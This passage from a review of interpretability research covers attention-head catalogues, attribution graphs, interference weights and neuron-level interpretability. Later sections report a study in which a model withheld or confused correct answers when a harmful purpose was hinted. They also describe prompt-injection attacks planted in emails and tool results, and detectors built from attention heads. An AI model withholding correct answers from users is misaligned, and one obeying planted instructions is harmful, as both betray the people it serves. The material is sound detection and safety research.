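The near-chance score on Qwen3 was for an attention output matrix, so it is directly relevant to attention. The developers of a competing method made the comparison, but they also tried settings more favourable to their rivals and still found scores near chance on the two larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues had obtained readable pieces in their own small model. So far, the evidence for widely shared previous-token attention comes from one small model and a method that may not carry over to larger ones.

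### One operation in many pieces

Luger and colleagues criticise autoencoders and low-rank sparse attention for having each learned unit write in a single direction. This makes units easy to describe. In principle, it can also handle polysemantic heads, because unrelated jobs usually write in different directions, and operations shared across heads, because the heads' outputs still add up to one direction. But copying and succession write something different for each attended token, so these methods have to split them across many units.

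For example, an induction head in GPT-2 Small gets one entry in a catalogue of heads, but it can write in 64 independent directions. Dividing it exactly into single-direction pieces could take 64 pieces, and an autoencoder could learn a separate feature for each of the model's 50,257 tokens. Each feature might have a clear description, such as "predicts 'you' by induction", but the full list would obscure the simple fact that the head copies whatever it attends to.

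The same problem affects parameter decomposition, whose pieces also write in one direction each. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, 15 query pieces and 226 value pieces are in use. Their method can group pieces that tend to be active together, but only at the same token position. In an induction head, the query acts at the current token and the key at an earlier one, so the method might never group the two. There is a partial remedy in the work of He and colleagues, where narrow heads that share a QK circuit often do related things, though in some groups the heads have no obvious connection.

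Splitting a head is sometimes right. The narrow arithmetic heads revealed conditions on the numbers that a broad label would have hidden, and a head with three unrelated jobs should be split into at least three units. But a rule of one direction per unit splits heads whether or not they do several jobs.

Luger and colleagues expect the right unit, the hypothetical attentional feature, to look roughly like an attention head, perhaps with fewer dimensions. They think many units might need only two to six directions, but some may need nearly as many as a full head. If they are right, catalogue entries would keep their form, since each unit would still have a rule for where to attend and a rule for what to write. Only the assignment of entries to the model's heads would have to change. Luger and colleagues propose trying existing decomposition methods on a few early-layer heads that people can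 already interpret.

### The defence of a network's own units

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the search for replacement units had been a mistake. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that a network's own mechanisms are its natural building blocks. Researchers had turned to learned features because single neurons seemed to do many unrelated things. But from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

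Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily take these for unrelated jobs. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as a single thing. Counting the jobs of attention heads raised the same difficulty.

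Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons output instead of what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active both in a text about a password-cracking tool and in a text about the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by what activates it. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

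Two other studies also weaken the general assumption that a model's built-in parts must be the wrong ones to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feedforward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, concludes that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

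But this evidence concerns neurons in the feedforward networks, and it may not extend to attention heads. Shone and Dunlap could interpret a neuron by its one fixed output vector, which a head doesn't have. There are also far fewer heads than neurons. Each layer of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 3,072 neurons but only six heads, so if a layer performs more than six attention operations, they cannot each have their own head.

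Cammarata argues that when a network has limited capacity, its neurons cover broader concepts instead of unrelated ones, so that one neuron might respond to many kinds of car. Some heads may behave like this, including the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5. The line-width head is a less clear case, because the line breaks, years and split words it handles share no obvious broader concept.

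The best argument for treating heads as natural units therefore applies only to particular motifs. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah thinks that most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, and takes this as a strong sign of an underlying attentional feature. The narrow heads, the rhyming verse and the pieces of head 5.5 all support the view that induction is more than a by-product of dividing attention into heads. Previous-token attention also reappears in other units, but in the one model where researchers have decomposed it, its boundaries do not match those of a head. It is not yet known whether motifs studied only in whole heads, such as same-set suppression, would survive a different decomposition.

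## What explaining whole-model behaviour requires

A catalogue of head motifs leaves most of a model undescribed, and many researchers have wanted something more complete. But "explaining the whole model" is a name for at least three different projects, and progress on one may do little for the others. Take a model that reads "36+62=" and produces "98":

- A complete account of mechanisms would describe how the model adds any two numbers, along with everything else it computes.
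- A trace of one output would identify all the important causes of "98" on this text.
- A readout would establish that the model represents 98 before producing it, or that it tends to answer sums correctly, without listing the steps.

A complete account of a model's behaviour must be able to stand in for the model on any text with almost no loss of accuracy, and it must be simple enough for someone to use. The model's own weights meet the first requirement perfectly but not the second, because nobody can understand them.

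Tracing one output is a smaller job than explaining the whole model's behaviour. The trace succeeds if it identifies all the important causes and correctly predicts what happens when researchers change one of them inside the original model. A successful trace may still be useless for explaining the model's output on any other text.

A readout succeeds if it correctly predicts what the model represents or will do, and does so better than methods that take less work, such as asking the model. The Jacobian lens is one example of a readout. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how much each number late in the model would change after a small change to each number in an earlier layer. Researchers average these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, and use the map to translate a vector from the middle of the model into concepts. In the October issue of Anthropic's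 *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that fits a separate map to each cluster of activations and mostly discards the clusters with poor results. This version more reliably revealed the intermediate values that the model used in its reasoning. The lens does not identify the components that computed those values, but it can succeed as a readout without doing so.

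### How an attribution graph explains one output

Anthropic's attribution graphs are a well-developed method for tracing single outputs. Each graph maps the features that contributed to one output and their effects on one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, building each graph in five steps.

1. They trained a *replacement model*. Its main part is a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the feedforward networks using sparse features. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's feedforward network and of every later one. The imitation of layer $l$ is

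$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} a^{k}\, W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l},$$

   where $a^{k}$ lists the activities of the features at layer $k$, nearly all of them zero. The transcoder for Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features. The replacement model keeps the original attention heads.

2. They corrected the replacement model for one prompt. At every layer and position, they subtracted the imitation from the true output and added the difference back as an *error term*, $e^{l} = y^{l} - \hat{y}^{\,l}$. They also fixed the attention weights and the normalisation scales at the values the original model had computed. On this one prompt, the corrected model's output matches the original's exactly.

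3. They computed the connections. With the attention weights and scales fixed, features affect one another linearly, so the input to a target feature $t$ is a plain sum,

$$\text{input}_t = b_t + \sum_{s} a_s\, w_{s \to t} + (\text{contributions from tokens and error terms}),$$

   where $b_t$ is a constant, $a_s$ is the activity of source feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$. The product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection.

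4. They pruned the graph. If $A$ is the table of connection strengths, made positive and scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to one, then the influence along paths of every length is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning kept the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. It typically removed about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduced the amount of behaviour explained by about a fifth.

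5. They grouped related features by hand, named the groups and tested them by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

In their best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features that promote the name of a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step because the researchers made the change in the original model rather than in the replacement.

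Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2.0 from Texas features, 1.2 from capital features, −0.5 from other features and 0.3 from error terms, for a total of 3.0. The sum is exact, but nobody knows what the 0.3 represents or what produced it. If the error terms supplied 2.5 of the 3.0, the sum would still be exact, but the graph would explain very little. The error terms guarantee an exact match with the original model, so the match is not evidence of a good explanation.

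The imitation is much worse without these corrections. In an 18-layer model that Anthropic used to develop the method, the largest transcoder's replacement model matched the original's most likely token on about half of a varied set of prompts. Errors in one layer also pass into later ones. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) had raised this problem for sparse autoencoders, which must be inserted at several layers at once to study circuits.

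Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement, not a measured share of the computation. They also said that even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples come from the successful quarter, so they show what the method can do at its best.

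### Why a head attends where it does

The first attribution graphs took attention patterns as given, which matters when comparing them with a head catalogue. A graph could show that information moved from "Texas" to the end of the sentence, but not why any head attended to "Texas".

For induction, this omits the most interesting part, which is why the head attends where it does. In the example about Nathan and Mary, the graph would include a connection from "athan" to the final "N", where the model predicts "athan" again. But it would omit the match between the two copies of "N", which made the head attend to "athan", because step 2 had already fixed the head's attention. For copy suppression, the graph would likewise omit the match that directs head 10.7's attention.

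Kamath and colleagues filled much of this gap in July 2025. They used the fact that an attention score is a product of two residual streams. If each stream is roughly a sum of active features with directions $d_f$, the score with which position $i$ attends to position $j$ becomes

$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} \approx \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; d_f W_{QK}\, d_g^{\top},$$

again leaving out the scaling. Each term measures how strongly a feature at the current position matches a feature at the earlier one. This is the calculation behind the two matches on "Aunt Mary Sue" and the vowel sounds in rhyming verse. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much of each connection in a graph passes through each head, so an analyst can identify the relevant heads and then ask why they attended there.

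The answer can still be long. With 50 active features at each position, one head's score for one pair of positions has 2,500 terms, plus others for whatever the features don't capture. The score is also only part of the explanation, because the softmax normalises it against the scores of all the other positions. The same-set suppression head attends to a foreign city largely because the home cities have low scores, which a breakdown of the foreign city's score alone would not show.

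*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes replacing every part of GPT-2, including attention, with learned features, using separate transcoders for the queries, keys, values and feedforward networks. About 10 to 20 query features and as many key features are active at each token, with more in later layers, and together they have to reproduce every head's attention pattern. The explanation then includes how the model chooses where to attend, but errors in imitating attention can also affect the result.

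### Why many single-prompt accounts do not make one general account

Researchers could not describe a whole model by combining attribution graphs, no matter how many they made, even if every graph were perfect.

One obstacle is that the connection strengths in a graph apply to only one prompt. A connection has the strength $a_s w_{s \to t}$, and for features at different positions, $w_{s \to t}$ also depends on where the heads attended. If the prompt changes, other features become active, the heads attend elsewhere, and the same two features may have no effect on each other. A graph for "36+62=" therefore contains no information about features that respond only to other numbers. It also omits features that were suppressed, even though their absence can be an important part of why the model did something.

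Sampling bias is another problem. If researchers can explain the model's behaviour on a quarter of the prompts they try, those prompts are probably shorter and involve simpler mechanisms than the rest. Adding more prompts of the same kind would make the account longer without making it representative.

Even a feature's name may not carry over from one prompt to the next. In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features in the middle layers were active on the word "green", had similar example texts and raised the logits of similar words. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature mattered for colour codes. When the model was asked for the hexadecimal value of green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for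 blue.

The two features differed mainly in which later features they affected. To summarise those effects over many texts, the researchers weighted each connection by how often its two ends are active together:

$$\text{TWERA}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,a_t\, a_s\, w_{s \to t}\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,a_t\,]}.$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over a large collection of text, and $w_{s \to t}$ covers only the direct route through the residual stream. A connection gets a low score if its ends are rarely active together, however large its weight. The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked a language model to find the one feature in each group that changed the model's answer. With the usual descriptions, the language model scored 0.446, on a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and random ranking gives 0.5. Adding the strongest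 later features improved the score to 0.355.

The improvement is modest, and ten groups is a small sample. The 0.446 is more worrying because it is barely better than guessing. A list of plausibly named features is therefore far from an account of what each feature does, and readers rely on such names to understand an attribution graph.

### Interference between weights

Instead of analysing prompts, researchers can read the connections between features directly from the weights, which are the same for every text. However, many of these connections may serve no purpose.

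A model usually represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions overlap. For example, three features might lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with three later features each reading a different one of these directions. Each later feature then receives 1 from the feature it reads and −0.5 from each of the other two. If the first three features are never active together, the −0.5s may do no harm, and there is little pressure during training to remove them. But someone reading the weights will still find nine connections, only three of which are useful.

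Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the unwanted connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to moving from graphs of single examples to an account of the whole model. The team studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid these weights. A feature that is inactive on a prompt contributes nothing to that prompt's graph, so most of the interference disappears.

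*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, August 2026) examines the problem in a real language model, a transformer with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The researchers replaced its feedforward network with 4,096 transcoder features and left the attention heads unchanged. They then calculated the direct connections among tokens, positions, features and logits, which they call virtual weights. There are about 331 million of these, over a hundred times the model's parameter count.

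For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" when completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The other parts of the model outweigh this weight, and "E" gets the highest overall score because every part scores it fairly high, even though no part ranks it first.

To separate such weights from useful ones, the researchers measured two things. The *helpfulness* of a weight is how much the average loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse, which they estimated as

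$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

In this formula, $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance is taken over tokens using their predicted probabilities $p$. A weight that adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.000045. A smaller weight that adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 2,300 times as much. Large weights can therefore be nearly irrelevant. The "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token.

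Large weights were sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and easy to understand. For one that responds to French word endings, they involved Arabic characters. Another feature is active on line breaks, but its largest positive inputs from the input layer came from positions in the text. These inputs were misleading because the attention head outputs nearly cancel them, so their sum is almost constant.

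Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1. But the remaining 15 per cent of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers also found that the helpful weights alone outnumber the original parameters, and they conclude that a better choice of features might give a shorter description. If so, the choice of features may be a bigger obstacle than the interference.

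A weight counts as ineffective if it hardly matters on the training text, but it could matter on unusual text, where its source and target might be active together. Removing such weights therefore clarifies normal behaviour but may hide some causes of abnormal behaviour, which is a further difficulty for anyone who wants guarantees.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

While this work continued, two of the field's leading teams moved away from complete explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence goes well. They now measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on present models that stand in for something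 researchers will need to do later. They also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only after these have failed.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave his reasons a day later in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He says he spent the first half of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model, and learned little from it. He learned more once the team asked what the autoencoders were good for. They were useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. These tools include linear probes, which are classifiers that look for one direction in the activations, and steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to or subtract from the activations.

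Nanda's other main example is an Anthropic safety test in which subtracting a single vector made a model less likely to treat its situation as a test. He says near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result. That seems right, but the researchers knew the concept in advance, and simple methods have the greatest advantage in such cases. The example is therefore weaker evidence about problems that nobody has yet thought to look for.

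The change also reflects doubts about whether the original goal is achievable. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda believes that the most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. The Google DeepMind team, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), says that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These behaviours involve large models, long chains of thought and agents acting in complex environments, and are much more complex than completing the Mary-and-John sentences.

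In Anthropic's own update of 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' cognition at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey was also the first-named author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, so the change of direction comes from someone who had led the ambitious work.

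Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models now do more of their reasoning outside the text they write, so reading that text may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. There have also been notable cases of unwanted behaviour in real systems, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Researchers need these answers now, whether or not a complete account would be possible in ten years. Anthropic's shift therefore gives less reason than Nanda's doubts do to think the complete account is infeasible.

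### The case for keeping the ambitious aim

One argument for the ambitious aim is that only a complete account could provide guarantees. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* gives the example of being sure that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks whether the pragmatic approach offers anything comparable or only makes existing safety strategies somewhat more effective. A guarantee would be far more valuable than another monitoring tool, but it would have to cover all relevant behaviour, including rare behaviour, and the tiny one-layer model shows how far we are from that.

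A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to judging research by its foreseeable uses, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. This is a fair point about the greatest discoveries, but it only considers research that succeeded. Plenty of other research with no foreseeable use never became useful, so the argument supports funding some ambitious work rather than making it the main priority.

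*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if researchers judge every method against simple baselines that do not look inside the model, the methods that survive will be those that improve a score, whether or not they increase understanding. It also criticises tools that translate activations into written explanations, because the text can describe thoughts the model never had. This is a real weakness, although a good proxy task should expose a tool that often makes this error.

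The most optimistic case comes from Cammarata at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. He argues that complete understanding looked hopeless partly because early researchers studied a network that was hard to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model from the 2010s, were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. Cammarata calls the improved network the first non-trivial neural network that he feels he mostly understands.

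Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of feedforward neuron activations at each step in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy against random text. Where activity was high, simulating an ablated neuron from its description undid 73 per cent of the damage that the method could at best have undone.

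The 73 per cent figure is the most relevant to a complete account and is impressive for a description in ordinary language. But it applies to single neurons in their most active range, with the rest of the model intact. If researchers replaced every neuron with its description at once, the errors would pass from layer to layer, as they do with transcoders. The 95 per cent figure comes from an easier test, since random text seldom activates a specialised neuron, and neither result covers attention.

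testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, questions whether tests of this kind match the original purpose of the field. Researchers wanted to explain and anticipate problems that arise when a model meets unexpected situations, so it matters which prompts they use to measure understanding. Success on common text is a necessary first step, but a description could be excellent there and wrong in the cases that prompted the research.

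There is still commercial interest in this work, even though two of the teams best known for pursuing its ambitious aim have made it a lower priority. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

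### Four strategies on the same tests

Critics often fault the catalogue for failing tests that the alternatives have not passed either. The table shows how the catalogue and each way of explaining whole-model behaviour do on four tests.

| Test | Head catalogue | Trace of one output | Complete account | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Recognised heads, no feedforward networks | Main causes of one output, for about a quarter of prompts tried | Everything in principle, but tens of millions of connections even for a one-layer model | Chosen concepts or tendencies, no mechanisms |
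| Faithfulness | Direct tests on the model's own heads, with large gaps in some rules | Exact only with error terms, though interventions can confirm the main steps | Small losses in the one-layer model, larger ones elsewhere | Correct predictions, which do not prove that a concept caused the output |
| Transfer to a new model | The same tests usually run unchanged | A new transcoder for the model and a new graph for each prompt | A new decomposition | The same recipe, fitted again |
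| Cost | High for each motif, low for each reuse | High for the transcoder, then hours of analysis per prompt | Highest | Often very low |

The catalogue does badly on coverage, as does every other method that describes mechanisms. Attribution graphs include the feedforward computations that the catalogue omits, which helps a lot in explaining how a model recalls a fact such as the capital of Texas, but each graph explains only one output. A catalogue entry covers only a small part of the computation on any text but applies to many texts.

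Faithfulness is easier to check for heads because they are the model's own parts. Researchers can ablate head 10.7 directly, whereas with an attribution graph they have to rely on a replacement model that imitates the original, then check the result by intervening on the original. The advantage is limited, because self-repair can make ablations misleading and the copy-suppression rule still doesn't specify how strongly the head will attend.

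The catalogue's clearest advantage is that its motifs transfer between models. An analyst with a new model can run the induction test on every head within minutes, and the test has already identified induction heads in several model families. Researchers have no comparable test for finding one transcoder's Texas feature in another model, although they can look for features with similar examples. Knowledge of motifs has also been useful outside the models where researchers found them. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, which process text with a fixed-size memory instead of standard attention.

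The amount of human work required is changing fastest. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that understanding one graph took a few hours of human work, even for a prompt of tens of words. Agents like those that described neurons for Tigges and colleagues could reduce this work for both graphs and catalogue entries. Saving labour would then be a weaker argument for cataloguing. The complete account would benefit least, because reducing labour doesn't remove error terms or make 50 million connections easier to understand.

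### Where the strategies compete and where they need each other

Researchers have to divide their time between cataloguing heads and building attribution graphs, but the results complement each other. A graph identifies which information influenced an output, and a catalogue entry gives a likely reason a head retrieved it. If most of a connection passes through a known induction head, an analyst can begin by checking whether the current token appeared earlier in the text, instead of examining thousands of feature pairs. The analyst still has to confirm that the head is performing induction on this text, since it may have other functions.

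Tracing outputs may also be a good way to find candidates for the catalogue, particularly operations that depend on meaning rather than repetition. Kamath and colleagues found the answer-selection head by tracing a model's answer to one multiple-choice question, and a search based on repeated random tokens would have missed it.

A complete account would also need something like the catalogue, with rules that summarise many connections at once. Without such rules, even the short copying rule of an induction head would become an enormous list of separate connections. Anthropic's attempt to read a whole model replaced the feedforward network with learned features but kept the attention heads as units. This illustrates the need for summary rules, though it doesn't prove that heads are the right units.

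The catalogue competes more directly with readouts. If a probe can reliably detect a concept, an analyst who only wants to know whether the concept is present has little reason to study the heads that carried it. Mechanisms become relevant when the analyst needs to know whether the concept *caused* the output. For example, the colour-code feature was active on the question about grass, and a readout might well have reported "green" from it, yet inhibiting the feature changed nothing.

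Cataloguing attention-head motifs and explaining whole-model behaviour conflict most when the goal is to guarantee that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. That guarantee requires accounting for every component that could contain one, including the feedforward networks and the many heads whose attention is diffuse. Recognising more induction heads hardly reduces the number of components left to explain. For this purpose, a method that could describe the components that fit no catalogue entry would be more useful than many more entries of the familiar kind.

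## Whether knowledge of motifs has helped detect unsafe behaviour

The fourth objection to the catalogue is that knowing the motifs may not have helped anyone detect unsafe behaviour. Researchers have used attention heads to study several kinds of bad behaviour, and they have done so in three ways:

- They take a motif they already know, find the heads that carry it out in a new model, and use those heads to detect the behaviour.
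- They collect examples of the behaviour and search for any heads that act differently on them.
- They use a known motif to explain behaviour that someone has already noticed.

Only a motif that can be used to detect unsafe behaviour is direct evidence that the catalogue helps. Searching for heads would work equally well if nobody had ever named an induction head. Explaining a behaviour can be valuable, but by then somebody has already detected it by other means.

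A detector also has to improve on simpler methods to justify the effort of building it. Suppose an AI agent has read a password in one document and is now writing an email to a stranger. A monitor could raise an alarm when a known copying head attends to the password. That might work, but so would a program that searches the outgoing email for the password. For each case below, it therefore matters whether someone could do as well by reading the output or by training a linear probe on the model's activations.

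### A model that gives the wrong answer under harm pressure

In the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when a user hints at a harmful purpose. They gave the model 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it answered every one correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, the model often chose the wrong option, and its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

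Guessing between two options would give 50 per cent, while a model that reliably hid the right answer would score close to zero. The accuracy figure could therefore mean that the model withheld the answer on about half the questions, or that the hint confused it on most of them. The researchers tested three explanations by looking inside the model:

1. The model might have come to treat the wrong option as true. But a feature for "correct answer" was still more active on the right option in 93 per cent of cases.
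2. The answer-selection heads, which normally attend to the right option and copy its label, might still have done so, with a later component reversing the choice. But these heads often attended to the wrong option themselves.
3. Something might have interfered with the heads' attention. The evidence supported this explanation.

Two of the feature pairs that make up these heads' attention scores mattered most. A feature for "a multiple-choice answer is needed" matched the "correct answer" feature and raised the score. A feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" interacted with features for harmful content and lowered the score. On ordinary text, "refuse and redirect" is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

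Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first pair gives the right option +3.0 and the wrong option +1.0, and the second pair gives them −2.5 and −0.2. The right option totals 0.5 and the wrong option 0.8, so the wrong option receives 57 per cent of the attention the two share. Without the second pair, the right option would receive 88 per cent.

The researchers compared the real interaction with those of 1,000 random pairs of features at the same kind of head to judge whether it was unusually strong. The real interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the random average. The model gives less attention to content it has marked as harmful, which often includes the correct answer. It does not seem to suppress correct answers as such, because the "refuse and redirect" feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature.

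Steering against the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. The result was the same when the researchers changed only the input to the queries of some middle-layer heads, which is good evidence that the effect works through attention. By contrast, weakening the harm feature on the right option did not consistently restore the answer, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over several features and layers. They also found that "refuse and redirect" interacts with parts of the residual stream that their features do not capture. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like a colleague's preliminary results.

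This study used a known motif to explain behaviour that people had already noticed. The researchers could measure the behaviour by marking the answers, without looking inside the model. Knowing about answer-selection heads did save them work by showing them which heads to examine and letting them rule out a late reversal. But the obvious detector to build from these findings would compare the option on which the "correct answer" feature is most active with the option the model gives, and warn when they differ, without using heads. On these questions the feature would be most active on the wrong option 7 per cent of the time.

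The study came closer to detecting unsafe behaviour when the researchers searched for other features that lower attention scores when paired with "refuse and redirect" at the same heads. They found one for users who list medical symptoms, whom the model usually advises to see a doctor. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one. Both kinds of refusal were already known, but a similar search could also reveal withholding that nobody has noticed.

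### Prompt injection and the focus score

An attacker can plant instructions in emails or web pages that an agent reads. If the agent follows them instead of the user's instructions, the prompt injection has succeeded. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) proposed detecting such attacks from a shift in attention. On ordinary inputs, certain heads attend from the last token of the prompt to the user's instruction. During an attack, they attend more to the planted instruction.

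The researchers found these heads in each model as follows:

1. They had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and paired them with an instruction to say a random word. For the attack versions, they added a planted instruction to each sentence.
2. For every head, they measured how much attention the last token gave to the real instruction. They kept the head if the averages for normal and attacked inputs were far enough apart,

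$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - \mu_{\text{attack}} > 4\,(\sigma_{\text{normal}} + \sigma_{\text{attack}}),$$

   where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

3. On a new input, they averaged the attention to the instruction over the heads they had kept. They called the result the focus score, and a low score suggests an attack.

Very few heads pass this test. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3 per cent did, or roughly three of 1,024. The detector performed much worse when it used every head.

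The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On one benchmark, using the three heads gave 0.986, using all heads gave 0.821, and a stricter rule that kept only about one head gave 0.869. The table compares the detector with others on two benchmarks. Ranges show the lowest and highest scores across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

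| Detector | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Prompt-Guard, a trained text classifier | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Protect AI's trained text classifier | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Asking the model whether the text is safe | 0.52–0.75 | 0.49–0.92 |
| Checking whether the model can still repeat a secret key | 0.27–0.99 | 0.45–0.70 |

These are excellent scores for a method that needs so little data, but a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of attacks and harmless inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can catch 95 per cent of attacks while flagging 5 per cent of harmless inputs. If one document in 1,000 contains an attack, the detector would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones among 100,000 documents.

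Hung and colleagues found their heads by searching for the behaviour. They mention induction heads and successor heads as earlier discoveries, but their selection rule uses neither these motifs nor a head's output. Even so, the search could have produced a new catalogue entry for heads that attend to the instruction the model is following. Such heads appeared in all five models, and a simple test can identify them. The entry would be useful if the heads kept this role on other kinds of text.

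### The same detector on AI agents

In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested whether attention heads selected on the original random sentences also detect attacks in AgentDojo, where an agent calls tools to do jobs such as banking. The earlier benchmarks present an attack as a short piece of text, but AgentDojo plants the instruction inside a long, structured tool result. Kawasaki and Lee also corrected a bug that had misplaced the boundary between instruction and data for some models. With these heads, the detector's average AUROC was 0.97 on the deepset benchmark but only 0.57 on AgentDojo.

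They then tried a more flexible detector, AttnDA, which uses every head. Leaving out a small stabilising term, the weight of head $h$ is

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sigma_{\text{attack}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{normal}}^2}.$$

Heads whose attention separates attacks from normal inputs more clearly get more weight, which can be positive or negative. The third option is a linear probe trained on the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average AUROC over five models.

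| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, heads from random sentences | Attention Tracker, heads from the same benchmark | AttnDA, same benchmark | Linear probe, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short texts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
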